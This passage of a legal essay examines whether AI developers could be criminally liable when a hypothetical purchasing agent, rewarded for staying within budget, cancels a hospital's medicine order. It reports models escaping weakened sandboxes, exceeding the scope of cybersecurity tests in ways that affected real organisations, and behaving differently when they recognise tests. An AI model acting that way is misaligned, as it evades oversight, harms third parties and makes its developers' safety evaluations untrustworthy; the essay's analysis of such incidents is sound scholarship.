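In *R v Evans* (2009), the Court of Appeal extended the rule. Gemma Evans had obtained heroin for her 16-year-old half-sister, Carly, and recognised the signs of an overdose after Carly injected it. She and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed instead of calling for help, and Carly died in the night. The court upheld Evans's conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. It held that people who have "created or contributed to" a situation normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save a life once they know, or ought to know, that the situation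 has become life-threatening.

The words "contributed to" counter the argument that the hospital created the danger by connecting the agent to its medicine orders, and "ought to know" makes it risky for a company to leave complaints unread. But showing that a company ought to have known would not be enough for every charge. In *R v G* (2003), two boys had burned newspapers behind a shop and caused £1 million of damage. The House of Lords held that recklessness in criminal damage requires actual awareness of the risk, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*. For a charge that requires this kind of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody read the complaints and understood what they meant.

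How quickly a person has to act depends on the circumstances. Ziff recounts a 1910 case, *Green v Cross*, in which a farmer's vermin trap caught a dog. The farmer asked a neighbour whether he owned the dog and did some chores before telling the police, and the dog spent about two hours in the trap. The judges held that magistrates could convict the farmer of cruelty for the delay, but that whether he had done enough was a question of degree.

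The prosecutor must also be able to show when the duty began. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Ceon Broughton, whose girlfriend had died after taking a drug he gave her at a music festival. An expert had put her chance of survival with medical help at 90 per cent, which left room for reasonable doubt about whether help would have saved her. The barristers at Albion Chambers add in *When morality and the law divides* that the expert never established when her condition had become life-threatening, and so when Broughton's duty had begun. A timeline that records only that the developer "knew about problems" would likewise fail to show when the developer's duty began.

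It is uncertain how far courts would apply this reasoning to a company. Miller was in the house with the fire, and Evans was in the room with her half-sister. The developer would never have met the patients in danger and might not know about their hospitals. A court might find this too remote to create a duty under criminal law. American authority is also scarce. In 1923 a Massachusetts court reasoned similarly about a fire, but Ziff found no later American opinion that considered the point. German law is a firmer basis for such a charge because manufacturers there are already expected to respond to accident reports.

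With a hosted model, the prosecutor may not need to rely on an omission. The developer's computers carry out every step the agent takes, so the developer is still doing something when the order disappears. This resembles *Fagan*, where the wheel stayed on the policeman's foot. But one judge dissented because he thought the driver had merely let the car stay where it was, and a court might say the same of a company that leaves its servers running.

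### What the EU's product liability rules add

European civil law already links liability to how long a manufacturer stays in control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury and certain other damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product, and according to the directive's preamble, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

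Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer remains in control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. The developer of a hosted purchasing agent therefore could not defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when it was released.

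The position of a developer that has published its weights is less clear. A literal reading of the definition of control might include a company that can post a corrected version whenever it likes. But under the preamble, manufacturers would not be liable for missing security updates when installation is beyond their control, for example when the owner does not install an update they have supplied. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away an agent to sell support for it may still be acting commercially.

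The hospital might itself count as a manufacturer. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. Connecting an office purchasing agent to a medicine-ordering system arguably changes the agent's purpose and its dangers. If the developer is liable as well, the hospital's part in the death would not reduce what the developer owes the patient's family.

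Liability under the directive does not make anyone a criminal. The family could win without showing that any employee had been careless, and the court could presume a defect if the developer refused to hand over relevant evidence. A prosecutor has neither advantage. The directive makes manufacturers pay when a lack of updates makes a product unsafe, but it does not require them to supply updates, so a prosecutor cannot use it to prove that the developer had a legal duty to act. It is more useful as a model for the timeline, because courts applying it assess a product as of the moment it leaves the manufacturer's control, which may be later than its release. Documents from the family's civil claim might also show when the staff learned of a danger.

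The EU has no companion law on fault for harm done by AI. A proposed AI Liability Directive, which would also have been civil law, was never adopted. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing them back.

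### The hospital case with a hosted model and with published weights

The timeline below assumes that orders were dropped in testing and that three other hospitals complained, both of which were only possibilities until now. Months are counted from the release.

| Month | Event | What the developer could do with a hosted model | What it could do with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | Engineers reward the agent for keeping within a budget | Choose another reward | Choose another reward |
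| −2 | In tests, the agent sometimes drops useful orders to meet a target | Retrain it or test it further | Retrain it or test it further |
| 0 | Managers approve the release | Delay it or exclude medical use | Delay it, exclude medical use in the licence, or keep the weights private |
| 10 | Another firm brings out the medicine-ordering system | Test the agent with it or block the connection | Test the agent with it and publish advice |
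| 12 | Three other hospitals report cancelled medicines | Block such cancellations for everyone, or withdraw the agent | Publish a warning, post a corrected version, close the download page |
| 18 | The hospital connects the agent, which cancels the order | Block the cancellation | Nothing, once the hospital has its copy |

With a hosted model, the complaints in month 12 are the best place to look for fault. The prosecutor can leave out the training reward, which was sensible at the time. The test results are evidence of what the staff knew, and the release may support a charge of negligence if the managers should have expected hospitals to use the agent. But from month 12, the developer had three reports of the failure that later killed the patient, and six months to prevent it from happening again. The charge might rest on a decision made at a meeting where managers read the reports, understood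 that a patient could die, and closed them without doing anything.

Withdrawing the agent immediately might have been the wrong response. Kolt notes that shutting down an agent in a high-stakes setting can be costly or impractical, and hospitals that depended on this one might have had trouble ordering anything. Requiring a pharmacist to confirm each cancellation of a medicine would have been a smaller step, and probably a reasonable one. If the developer had promptly added that check and it had failed, a charge would be hard to justify.

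Without the complaints, hosting the model changes much less. The developer could still have blocked the cancellation, but nobody there had a particular reason to. The prosecutor could argue that the staff should have noticed failures in the usage logs. That would be negligence at most, and the argument would depend on what careful companies monitor and what their contracts allow them to read.

If the weights had been published, the developer could not have changed the hospital's copy. But the hospital installed the agent only in month 18, six months after the complaints. If it downloaded the agent from the developer's own page, a prominent warning there might have prevented the death, and closing the page would at least have forced the hospital to look elsewhere. In that case, the developer's last relevant decision was to leave the page as it was. Posting a warning would have been like Miller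 calling the fire brigade. If the hospital got its copy from another website, the developer could only have hoped that a public warning would reach it.

If nobody had complained, the release would be the last decision that mattered. A company that publishes its weights has fewer later chances to be at fault, which might seem to reward it for giving up control early. But the managers who approve such a release know they won't be able to correct the copies people download. A careful company would therefore test the agent more thoroughly before publishing it than before offering it as a hosted service, and a court should judge the decision to publish by that higher standard.

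## Proving what the developer foresaw

Once a timeline shows who decided what and when, the prosecutor must prove what those people foresaw, or should have foreseen, when they made their decisions. This is the hardest step in the hospital case, because the medicine-ordering system did not exist at the time of the release and nobody at the developer could have foreseen the cancelled order itself. But few crimes require such exact foresight, so much depends on how the court describes the harm.

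### This death, a death or some harm

Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, ask what somebody who switches on a self-driving car would have to foresee before a court could blame them for a fatal crash. It might be the death of one particular family, the broader danger of hitting a pedestrian, or no more than a sense that "something might go wrong". The same choice arises in the hospital case:

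| Description of the harm | In the hospital case | Could the managers have foreseen it at release? |
|---|---|---|
| One particular event | The agent cancels this patient's order | No |
| A kind of harm | Somebody dies because the agent drops an order they depend on | Perhaps, if they expected hospitals to use the agent |
| Some harm or other | The agent does something unwelcome | Certainly |

No developer would ever be guilty if courts required proof that the developer foresaw the particular event. But if foreseeing harm of any sort were enough, nearly every developer would be guilty, because everyone knows that machines sometimes fail. Giannini and Kwik point out that this broader test would amount to liability without fault.

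The definition of the offence usually determines what the accused must have foreseen. Homicide under the *Model Penal Code* requires fault about somebody's death, but the accused need not know who will die, when or how. A man who fires a rifle into a passing train is reckless about killing even if he cannot see any passengers. If the agent had ruined the hospital's equipment and nobody had died, the prosecution could prove criminal damage by showing only that the developer foresaw damage.

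How the death came about still matters as evidence, because people rarely realise that somebody may die unless they have some idea of how it could happen. Giannini and Kwik contrast a driver with bad brakes, who can easily picture the accident, with the owner of a self-driving car that malfunctions briefly because of a reflection off a rooftop. The owner may never have imagined such a thing, and in their view the range of things a failing AI system could do is theoretically limitless. A jury would probably want at least a rough account of how the release could lead to a death. In the hospital case, the managers could have reasoned that hospitals buy supplies, that this agent drops orders to save money, and that some hospital orders keep people alive. They did not need to know anything about the ordering system, which did not yet exist.

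Legal systems also differ on how likely the harm must be, and on what the accused must have felt about it. German and Dutch law both recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. Dutch courts require a considerable chance of the result, while German courts require only some chance. A person who foresees the result but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen is merely negligent. Suppose a manager wrote before the release, "A hospital could get this badly wrong, but I'm sure their pharmacists will check." In Germany that email would help the manager against a charge of intentional killing, because it shows trust rather than acceptance. In a US state that follows the Code, the same email could help prove recklessness, because it shows the manager knew of the risk.

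### The philosophers' dispute about tracing

Philosophers have had a similar argument about moral blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), hold that people are responsible for what they do only if they have a certain kind of control over it. A drunk driver may have lost that control by the time of the crash, but Fischer and Ravizza still count the driver as responsible, because the loss traces back to an earlier time when the driver had control and chose to drink. This tracing principle applies only if it was reasonable to expect the person, at that earlier time, to foresee what the choice might lead to.

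In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas argued that people often fail this condition in cases where others still want to blame them. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is told to lay off some employees and does it rudely and without sympathy. Jeff is by now such a jerk that he may be unable to act otherwise. He became one on purpose at 15, because he had noticed that jerks were more popular with girls. But no 15-year-old could be expected to foresee that this would someday make layoffs more painful for people he had not yet met. Vargas thought such cases were common enough to be a serious problem for theories that rely on tracing.

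Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas had described the outcome too specifically. Young Jeff could not have foreseen those particular dismissals, and perhaps not that he would ever dismiss anyone. But he could easily have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough.

The reply seems right about Jeff, because treating people badly is what being a jerk consists of. It works less well for a homicide charge. "He will treat some people badly" is specific enough for moral criticism of a manager's manners, but a developer who could foresee only that its agent would "serve some people badly" would not have foreseen a death. The developer's engineers rewarded the agent for keeping within a budget, and dropping orders is a predictable result of a strong enough preference for saving money. The developer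 could therefore foresee dropped orders, much as Jeff could foresee treating people badly. To prove that it could also foresee a patient's death, the prosecutor needs evidence about who was going to use the agent.

### Knowing that the agent is unpredictable

A prosecutor might argue that this evidence is unnecessary because the developer released its agent knowing that it could not predict what the agent would do in new settings. English courts treat a drinker as reckless for taking a similar risk, and the prosecutor could ask them to treat the developer the same way.

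Goldberg and colleagues think English courts are wrong to treat the drinker as reckless. To convict someone as if they had been reckless, a court needs an earlier fault equivalent to recklessness, and they argue that getting drunk is not. Recklessness means that the accused personally foresaw a specific risk in what they were doing, whereas getting drunk shows only that a reasonable person would have foreseen that some unspecific risk would arise later. A drinker may deserve blame for taking that risk, but calling it recklessness about an assault mislabels the fault at best, and at worst leads to undeserved punishment.

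Part of this objection doesn't apply to many developers. A court has to assume that a drinker knows the effects of alcohol, but a developer's staff have often written that their models are unpredictable, so the prosecutor can prove that they personally knew it. The other part still applies, because their knowledge was still unspecific. Giannini and Kwik describe a developer who knows that the AI might malfunction in some unidentified situations and releases it anyway to save time. They write that such a developer is aware of a risk, but "not any risk in particular".

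A comparison with driving may help to resolve this, though the one with drinking does not. A man who drives blindfolded through a town at noon cannot predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit a wall first. He is still reckless about killing someone, because he knows there are people in the streets. Suppose he instead drives blindfolded around his own fenced field and kills a trespasser asleep in the long grass. He was just as unable to predict where the car would go, but he may well not have realised that anyone could die. The two cases differ in what he knew about the place.

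A developer, then, may have only a vague idea of how its agent will fail, provided it has a clear idea of where and how the agent will be used. Managers who knew that their agent was unpredictable and that hospitals were about to use it for medicines without a human check foresaw the kind of risk of death that homicide requires. Whether the risk was substantial and unjustified is a further question. Managers who expected only offices and warehouses to use the agent are closer to the man in the field, although a company that lets anyone download its agent cannot be sure who will use it. Sales presentations, letters from customers and early download records may therefore matter more than anything the engineers wrote about the model. This approach is also consistent with the objection that Goldberg and colleagues raise, since the prosecutor proves awareness of the risk that the offence is about,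 not a substitute for it.

### The black-box defence

The developer's lawyers may reply that foreseeing the failure was impossible because modern AI is a black box. Even the people who build a model often cannot explain how it arrives at a particular output. Giannini and Kwik accept that a court could find this argument persuasive. If no reasonable person could have known of the danger, even a charge of negligence would fail.

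Lawyers who used AI to write court papers have already tried a version of this defence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injured airline passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a US federal court that cited six judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. In this and similar cases, the lawyers said they had not known that an AI system could invent things. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. The paper models the part of a language model that weights each earlier piece of text. When the user asks about an unsettled point of law, the running total of these weights drifts. In the paper's worked example, the language model produces six correct pieces of legal reasoning and then, at a step that can be calculated, a fictitious precedent.

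Their model is deliberately simplified and uses hand-picked numbers, so it cannot predict when a real system will fail, but the legal argument does not need that prediction. By 2024 the American Bar Association and several state bars had told lawyers to learn the limitations of generative AI before using it for clients, and after that a lawyer could hardly call an invented citation unforeseeable. Publicity can make a kind of failure foreseeable even if nobody can predict a particular instance. The same would be true of agents that sacrifice something important to meet a numerical target, so a developer would have a better excuse for releasing one in 2020 than in 2026.

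In the worked example, a run of correct answers leads the user to trust the system just before it goes wrong. A developer can make the same mistake with test results.

### How much 3,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose the developer's staff ran the purchasing agent through 3,000 simulated tasks and never saw it try to meet a target by cancelling an order the customer needed. The managers might conclude that the danger was negligible.

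To check this, let *p* be the chance of a violation on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing 3,000 of them without a violation is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If the agent's true violation rate were higher than about 0.1 per cent, a clean run of about 3,000 tests would happen less than one time in 20. This 0.1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound, and dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same figure. The tests therefore cannot rule out about 1,000 violations once customers have given the agent a million tasks. To reduce the bound to one violation in a million tasks, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

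The true number might still be zero. If another developer saw three violations in its 3,000 tests, 0.1 per cent would be its best estimate of the rate instead of an upper limit, with a plausible range of about 200 to 2,900 violations in a million tasks. Its managers would know that the agent commits such violations and, with enough customers, will do so again. After a clean run, managers know only that they have not ruled violations out. That is weak evidence of recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk and not just a lack of proof that there is none.

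The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the staff wrote 30 scenarios and varied each one slightly 100 times, the 3,000 results may reveal little more than 30 tests would. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real work for a test, only the other 300 tests help predict how it will behave in real use. Similarly, if only 30 of the 3,000 tasks involved medical supplies, and the agent treats those orders differently from orders for printer paper, only those 30 help predict how it will handle medical orders.

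| Tests that count | Clean tests | Upper bound per task | Violations not ruled out in a million such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Those that the agent did not recognise as tests | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Those involving medical supplies | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

A prosecutor should use these figures to show what the managers had reason to believe, not as a forecast. Most violations would not kill anyone. But if the managers expected hospitals to use the agent and knew that only 30 tests had involved medical supplies, they knew the company had barely examined the most dangerous use. That would support a charge of negligence, and might support one of recklessness if a colleague had also told them what a missed medicine could do.

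### What developers have put in writing

The purchasing agent is invented, but developers of real agents now publish a lot about how often their agents misbehave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with its main releases, describing how it tested the model and what it found. In one test, the testers place a model in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that they have deliberately weakened, and count how often the model uses login credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

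Such figures are more useful to a prosecutor than a general admission that AI is unpredictable, because they show how often a particular kind of misconduct occurs. If an agent had broken into another company's computers, a rate of 39 per cent would be strong evidence that anyone who had seen the figure knew of the danger. It would prove much less in a homicide case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, while the comparison with Mythos 5.2 appeared in November. The comparison alone does not prove what anyone knew in June, so a prosecutor would also have to find out when staff first saw such results.

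Companies sometimes say that they knew about a type of failure before it caused trouble. In summer 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that the company had described both faults "in previous system cards".

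That comes close to an admission that the company had foreseen this kind of failure, although a prosecutor would need to check that the relevant cards were older than the decision. The second fault also describes the hospital case well, because an agent that cancels a medicine to meet a cost target is doing harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If the purchasing agent's developer had written the same sentence before its release, the prosecutor could prove that the developer foresaw the failure, but would still have to prove that it foresaw where the failure might happen.

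A developer can have a record without knowing what is in it. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, among transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The wider search found nothing else as serious. An unread transcript can support an argument that a careful company would have looked sooner, but it cannot prove that anybody consciously took a risk.

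Some documents record how big the company thought the risk was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour may appear only in certain contexts and be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". This is almost exactly the kind of knowledge the drinker has. In the same report, Anthropic nevertheless judges the expected harm from such unknown misbehaviour to be low. An honest estimate like that helps the defence against a charge of recklessness, because the Code requires awareness of a substantial risk. It doesn't protect against negligence if a reasonable expert would have put the risk much higher. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

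Developers also know something about whether good behaviour carries over to new settings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. When a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer that has read this cannot train its agent on the spending-target test until it passes and then treat the pass as evidence of how the agent will behave in hospitals. The results also suggest that some training methods carry over better than others, so a prosecutor can point to a precaution the developer could have taken.

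In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer that released a model after that date would find it hard to argue that everyone expected a model that behaved well in tests to behave well elsewhere, but the statement doesn't prove what people knew at the time of earlier releases.

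### Models that recognise tests

The calculation about the purchasing agent supposed that it might recognise tests, and real models increasingly do. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. It was doing so in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures are from the system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. The UK AI Security Institute used a broader measure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

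The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. A violation rate of 3.1 per cent might be accurate, or much too low because the model behaved better when it recognised a test. In court, a developer that relied on a low rate while knowing that its model often recognised tests would have to explain why it trusted the number. But an unmeasured effect doesn't prove that there was a danger. The prosecutor would do better to show that the developer chose not to measure the effect when it could easily have done so, for example by comparing the agent's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tasks that looked like ordinary work.

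Most companies have not published anything as detailed as Anthropic's documents. A prosecutor could use one company's findings against another, but mainly to show what a careful developer would have known. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need evidence that the accused had read those findings, such as a link in an email or a summary in meeting minutes.

### Using the system's own records as proof

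If nobody wrote down what they foresaw, the prosecutor might look for evidence in the AI system itself. *Operational Agency* proposes a legal fiction in which a court would treat what the system does as evidence about the people who built it, without treating the system as a person. The system's goal would indicate their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would indicate what they could foresee, and its safeguards would indicate how much care they took. A reward designed to get around copyright protection would point to an intention to infringe. A goal of maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences would point to recklessness or negligence about harmful content.

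Under the proposal, evidence of foresight can come from two places. The first is the warnings that a system generates as it works, such as confidence scores and notes of possible rule violations. A drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its own data predicted it, and the same should apply to a developer whose logs showed a risk. *Operational Agency* compares developers with the tugboat operators in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), whom a US court faulted for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few other operators carried them. Developers arguably have a weaker excuse, because they already have the warnings and only need to read them.

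The training data is a second source of evidence about what the developer foresaw. A model trained on many documents about a danger in a sense contains knowledge of it, and the proposal would attribute that knowledge to the developer. According to the proposal, courts have not yet settled how far this should go.

The argument from logs is sound for logs that existed before the decision. If the purchasing agent's test logs had repeatedly included a line such as "cancelling this order may leave the customer without essential stock", the managers should have known about the problem. Logs from the hospital's computers, written eighteen months later, can show what the agent did but not what anyone at the developer foresaw at release. If the developer hosts the model, such later logs could be used as evidence against it from the day its staff could read them.

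Information inside an AI system does not prove that anyone at the developer knew it. In October 2023 a self-driving car made by Cruise dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision and made the car pull over. The car had information that could have prevented the injury, but no employee had it in time to act. A court that treated the car's data as the employees' knowledge would be attributing to them a state of mind they did not have.

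The argument from training data is much weaker. Large models learn from much of the internet, including medical textbooks, accident reports and crime novels. If a developer foresees whatever its training data describes, it foresees nearly every harm that anyone has written about, and the court is back to asking whether something might go wrong. The precedents that *Operational Agency* relies on do not go so far. In the Ford Pinto case, for example, the evidence was cost-benefit analyses that people at the company had prepared. The precedents are also mostly civil, and the proposal refers to constructive knowledge, meaning what a person ought to have known. In criminal law, that can establish negligence, but not recklessness or intent.

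A more modest version of the idea seems useful. Before a release, a developer can ask the model to list where customers might use it and the worst mistake it could make in each place. If the purchasing agent had listed hospitals and missed medicines, the staff who read the list would have foreseen the danger. If nobody asked, the prosecutor could argue that a careful company would have done so, since it would have taken only an afternoon. But an expert should not ask the model for the first time after the patient's death, because it is easy to get a model to "predict" an event when the person writing the question already knows what happened. The defence could fairly call the answer hindsight.

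### Whether this punishes companies for testing

A company that tests its agent thoroughly and publishes the results creates evidence that a careless competitor does not. If prosecutors use this evidence to prove that the company was aware of a risk, companies may decide it is safer not to test. Giannini and Kwik raise the same concern about the owners of self-driving cars. They quote the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, who warned a House of Lords committee that the law gives people "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what a machine-learning system is doing.

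A serious problem with charges that require recklessness is that staff who measured a danger may be guilty, while staff who never thought about it are not. For deaths, the law reduces this difference by also punishing negligence, at least when it is gross. A company can then be at fault for skipping an obvious test, although its managers would usually face a lighter sentence than managers who knew of the danger. For less serious harms, negligence may not be an offence, and ignorance would then be a complete defence.

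Deliberate ignorance offers less protection than genuine ignorance. A manager who cancels a test because the result might be embarrassing already suspects something, and if they suspect that the agent could kill somebody, they are aware of a risk. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, the *Model Penal Code* also treats a person as knowing it if they were aware of a high probability that it existed, unless they actually believed that it did not. The prosecutor would still need evidence of the suspicion, which is hard to find if the manager was careful not to write it down.

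Tests help honest companies as well. A developer that found its agent dropping orders, added a confirmation step and tested the agent again has good evidence that it took reasonable care. Publishing the results adds fairly little to its legal risk, because investigators with a warrant can usually obtain unpublished ones. Publishing them may reduce the risk, since a hospital that has read about the problem can guard against it. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would help much less, because it does not tell the hospital what to guard against.

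Under American evidence law, if a shopkeeper repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise shopkeepers might be afraid to make repairs. A legislature could protect published test results in the same way. But that would also protect a company that published an alarming result and then released the agent unchanged, which is a clear case of recklessness.

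It seems better to admit the results as evidence and have the court focus on what the company did about them. In the hospital case, the charge should rest on what the managers did once they knew that engineers had seen the agent drop useful orders, and knew who was likely to use it. The engineers' discovery should not itself be the basis of the charge, since finding such faults was their job. Legislators could also remove the advantage of staying ignorant by making it an offence to skip certain tests.

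## Connecting the developer's decision to the harm

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the company and its safety driver, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped their investigation of Uber. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* opens with this case, which Bo thinks is typical of a tendency to blame the person using such a machine and overlook the people who built it.

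The developer's lawyers in the hospital case would try to use the same tendency. They could admit that the managers took an unjustified risk with people's lives and still argue that the release did not cause the patient's death, because the agent and the hospital both acted afterwards. Homicide is a result offence, so the prosecutor has to prove causation as well as fault.

### Whether the patient would have died anyway

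Courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct (the but-for test). The release easily meets this test, because the hospital could not have installed the agent if the developer had not released it. The developer should not escape responsibility by arguing that the hospital would otherwise have used a rival's agent, which would have cancelled the same order. Similarly, a gunman cannot escape conviction by proving that his accomplice would have fired if he had not.

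The test is harder to meet when the developer is charged over a failure to act, because the prosecutor has to prove that the missing step would have saved the patient. In the Broughton case, a 90 per cent chance of survival with medical help was not enough. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, describes a similar German decision from 1987. A husband had failed to call an ambulance for his injured wife, and the court acquitted him of homicide because nobody could show with practical certainty that surgery would have saved her. Some German scholars would convict if the failure clearly raised the risk of death. The article calls this view morally forceful but leaves open how a prosecutor could prove a lost chance beyond reasonable doubt.

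Prosecutors of AI developers have the advantage that an expert can give the same model the same hospital records a thousand times, with and without a rule that a pharmacist must confirm each cancellation. This would show how reliably the rule stops the agent, but not whether a busy pharmacist would have clicked "confirm", so the prosecutor would also need evidence from the hospital's staff.

### Whether the death came from the risk that made the release wrong

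The but-for test counts far too many things as causes. Under this test, a killer's great-grandparents also caused the killing, as Stark (2025) notes in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* when discussing the legal philosopher Andrew Simester. Courts therefore apply a second test to narrow the list.

The *Model Penal Code* generally requires the harm to fall within the risk the accused was aware of (for recklessness) or should have been aware of (for negligence). A different harm can still count if it is of the same kind and not too remote or accidental. Bo reports that some German theories reach a similar result with a test of whether the accused created or increased a risk that the law in question was meant to prevent.

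In the UK Supreme Court case *Hughes*, the defendant was driving carefully, but without insurance or a full licence, when a man who was overtired and high on heroin swerved into his path and died. Hughes was charged with causing death by driving while unlicensed and uninsured. The accident would not have happened if he had stayed at home, but the court held that he had not caused the death, because nothing about the way he drove had contributed to it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes the case to stand for a general principle that the danger a prohibition is meant to prevent must have contributed to the harm.

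Applied to the developer, this test requires a connection between the death and a particular fault. Suppose the managers' only proven failing was that they never checked whether outsiders could steal customers' passwords through the agent. However serious that failing was, it would have nothing to do with the patient's death. But if they had failed to check what the agent would give up to meet a spending target, the death would be connected to that failing, because the check was meant to reveal dangers like the agent cancelling a medicine to meet such a target.

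### The rule about free human acts

A developer may not be responsible even for a harm of the right kind if somebody else's later decision produced it. In the leading English case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an adult of sound mind who had made a voluntary and informed decision to take the drug. The rule comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of responsibility.

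Courts do not apply this rule consistently. In *R v Blaue*, a man was guilty of manslaughter even though the woman he stabbed died after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds. In another case, a man used a hostage as a shield and police officers shot her. The court held him responsible for her death, although the police were also found negligent in a civil case. Careless medical treatment rarely relieves the person who inflicted the wound of responsibility.

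*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg explains these decisions better. According to Feinberg, the more expectable a later act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not the act is voluntary. A court should also consider how strongly the first person provoked the later act. An attacker who inflicts an appalling injury largely brings about the victim's drastic reaction, whereas a drastic reaction to a mild insult is mostly the insulted person's own doing.

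Under Hart and Honoré's rule, an AI developer can avoid responsibility by pointing to any later person who knew what they were doing. Under Feinberg's, the developer must also show that it had little reason to expect what that person did.

### Can an AI agent's choice break the chain?

Hart and Honoré's rule was made for human beings, and its justification does not extend to software. The criminal law scholar Glanville Williams defended the rule by arguing that the later person "replaces" the earlier one as the responsible actor. An AI agent cannot replace anyone in this sense, because no court can convict it. If the agent's choice broke the chain of causation, the law would be treating it as a responsible adult only to acquit its developer, while otherwise treating it as equipment.

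A court could instead treat the agent's choice as it treats a natural event. In the New Zealand case *R v Hart*, a man assaulted a woman and left her, unconscious or nearly so, on a beach below the tide line, where she drowned. On Simester's analysis, as Stark explains it, the man is connected to her death because he put her where the tide would foreseeably reach her, even though he did not cause it to come in. If he had left her above the tide line and an abnormally high tide had drowned her, he would not be connected to her death in this way.

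Feinberg's test for human acts also depends on what could be expected, so it matters little that an agent is much less regular than a tide and, unlike water, selects among options. Whether we treat the agent like a tide or like a person, its choice of means should break the causal chain only if it was so strange that the developer had no reason to guard against anything like it. Cancelling an expensive order to meet a budget is not strange for an agent whose developers rewarded it for staying within budgets.

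California has adopted a similar position for civil cases. Under AB 316, approved in 2025, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm.

### When an agent goes off on a frolic

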